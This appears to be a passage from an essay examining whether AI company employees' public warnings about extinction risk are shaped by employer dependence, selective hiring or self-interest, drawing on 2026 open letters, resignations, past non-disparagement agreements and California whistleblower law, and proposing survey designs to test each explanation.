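In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with the signatures of more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If the letter reached 5,000 employees, about 22 per cent signed, and if it reached 20,000, fewer than 6 per cent did. The organisers of the 1985 pledge against Star Wars could report that 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed, which is a much better measure of opinion there.

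The companies' approval is a bigger problem. An employee who signs a letter that his employer endorses takes little risk, and one who isn't worried about AI may sign to please his manager. The signatures may still be sincere, but they are weak evidence that the signers would disagree with their companies. Anyone who signed before knowing that the company would approve took a greater risk.

The companies' leaders have since said similar things. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, Amodei also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models. So an Anthropic employee who favours a slowdown now agrees with the company's chief executive.

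Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Amodei's proposal doesn't go far enough. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If employees signed a letter demanding that their companies stop on their own, their signatures would be better evidence of independence than 1,100 signatures on a letter the companies liked, because they would be asking for something their employers had not offered.

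On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his charge that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a statement, so he probably meant what he said. His resignation doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him, since those who were not worried had no reason to announce that they were staying.

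Some people who shared his worry stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said publicly that week that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). So people paid by a leading AI company do sometimes speak publicly about the risk of extinction.

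The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore more useful for learning how worried employees explain their choices than for estimating how many employees are worried.

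### What staff are free to say

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its terms allowed it to cancel the shares of anyone who refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring without signing and expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox reported the terms. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from the promise.

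A former employee's silence before May 2024 therefore does not show that he was content. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for "a right to warn" about the dangers of AI. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signers argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

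Thirteen people signed a letter that criticised their companies, while more than 1,100 signed one in 2026 that two of the companies endorsed. Employees' opinions may have changed less than their permission to express them.

Companies can still dismiss researchers and require them to keep information confidential. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said a memo he sent to the board about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this without the company's records, but colleagues who believed his account would have had reason to be careful about raising concerns.

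Confidentiality affects whether an employee gives a warning and how well he can support it. He can usually say that he is frightened, but he may not be able to publish the test results that frightened him. Readers then have to take his word for it, as they had to take a cleared physicist's word about secret weapons research.

Since January 2026, a California law has given more protection to employees who assess or manage safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. Their employers can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously. The law doesn't give the same protection to employees who take evidence to a newspaper, or to engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. Polls and counts of resignations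 wouldn't record confidential reports to the attorney general, so private reporting could rise even if public alarm fell.

### Does dependence dampen concern?

The best evidence that AI researchers' views of risk follow their employers concerns what they say publicly. Criticizing OpenAI could once cost departing employees a lot of money, and its current employees withheld their names when they asked for the right to warn about risks. Coxon, an insider, wrote that many executives and senior researchers also choose their words to the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, companies' public statements make their leaders seem less worried than they are. However, he named nobody and had just quit in protest.

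There is much less evidence that depending on an employer changes what AI researchers believe. It is plausible, because people in experiments sincerely favoured the side an experimenter had given them, but Field's comparison is too small to test it.

Dependence could also change what a researcher thinks follows from the danger without changing his estimate of it. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Someone in his position has a good deal to gain from believing that his job reduces the chance of extinction, because otherwise he would have to leave, but little to gain from believing that the chance is 10 per cent instead of 5. His belief about his job may well be true, but a survey that collected only estimates of the probability of extinction would miss the judgment that his employment is most likely to affect.

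### Do companies attract people who are already worried?

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and the company has always presented safety as its purpose. People who fear AI are therefore very probably more likely to apply there. Coxon thought many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Both companies profit from AI, so financial interest alone does not explain the difference he noticed, but hiring could.

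Some AI companies recruit doubters, at least for their safety teams, whereas critics of Cold War laboratories usually suspected those laboratories of keeping doubters out. Departures counteract this selection, since a poll of Anthropic's staff would have missed Coxon once he had left. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's series, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

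### Does alarm serve the people who raise it?

In his August 2026 essay on Benjamin Wilson's book about arms-control advisers, Matias argues that fear can be profitable. When well-funded experts tell "apocalyptic tales of future AI", he wonders whether they want something like the military-industrial complex and the job security it brought. A company that convinces officials its product could end the world also convinces them that the product is powerful and that only people like its staff understand it. Attention to speculative dangers can also distract from harms that people can already see.

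Matias is also suspicious of whistleblowers, whom he describes as heroes created by the media. He says the role sometimes lets insiders keep profiting from an industry they mildly criticise. That description fits Coxon, who left, less well than it fits a well-paid employee who warns of disaster but stays. Matias also thinks the industry can steer policy by defining words such as "safety" and "alignment", as Wilson says strategists once did with "stability".

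He applies the same test to himself. He says that when he and other researchers outside the industry call for independent evaluation of AI, they are "also making a financial argument", because they want stable jobs for the people who would do it. Some company researchers also acknowledge their financial interest. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

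A claim can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true. Dobzhansky thought that fear of radiation might bring geneticists money, and radiation does cause cancer. But a speaker's interest affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. If an expert with much to gain from alarm would warn of it 80 per cent of the time when it was real and 60 per cent when it was not, the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13 per cent. If an expert with nothing to gain would warn 60 per cent of the time when it was real and 6 per cent when it was not, the warning should raise the estimate to about 53 per cent.

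The estimate should not go down in either case. Learning that a warning was profitable gives a reader reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

It is also unclear whether alarm has helped the companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. Seventy-three per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI down would be a good thing. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. A company that used fear as advertising would run a considerable risk of regulation, although an established company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

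### What would separate the three explanations

The explanations differ most in what they predict about time and privacy.

| Explanation | When people join a company | While they work there | Anonymous answers compared with public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence dampens concern | About as worried as similar researchers elsewhere | Become less worried, or say less | More worried, if they are censoring themselves |
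| Companies attract worried people | More worried from the first day | Change little | Much the same |
| Alarm serves its makers | No clear prediction | Sound more alarmed when money or regulation is at stake | Less worried, if they are exaggerating |

Anonymous answers, like the physicists' private letters, can't reveal sincere bias.

More than one of these explanations could be correct, in which case the results of a single survey could easily be misleading. Suppose people who join an AI company put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent on average, and university researchers put it at 12. If three years at the company lower its employees' average to 12, a survey taken then will show no difference between the groups, because the large effects of hiring and employment will have cancelled out.

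As with the toxicologists, a study would need to survey the same people repeatedly as they take and leave jobs. The survey should be anonymous and record each person's employer, team, shares, grants and donated compute. Separate questions should cover how large the danger is, whether it is worth accepting and whether the respondent's own work reduces it. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between company and university researchers would require about 400 people in each group. The London survey may have had enough company researchers for that, but it questioned each person only once.

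Two situations could serve as rough experiments. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, so researchers could compare what the same people said about the company before and after. If they became much more critical within weeks, they had probably been holding back. And if a company offering free compute had more applicants than it could supply, it could choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would have been alike beforehand, so any later difference in how they judged the company's models could be attributed to the free compute.
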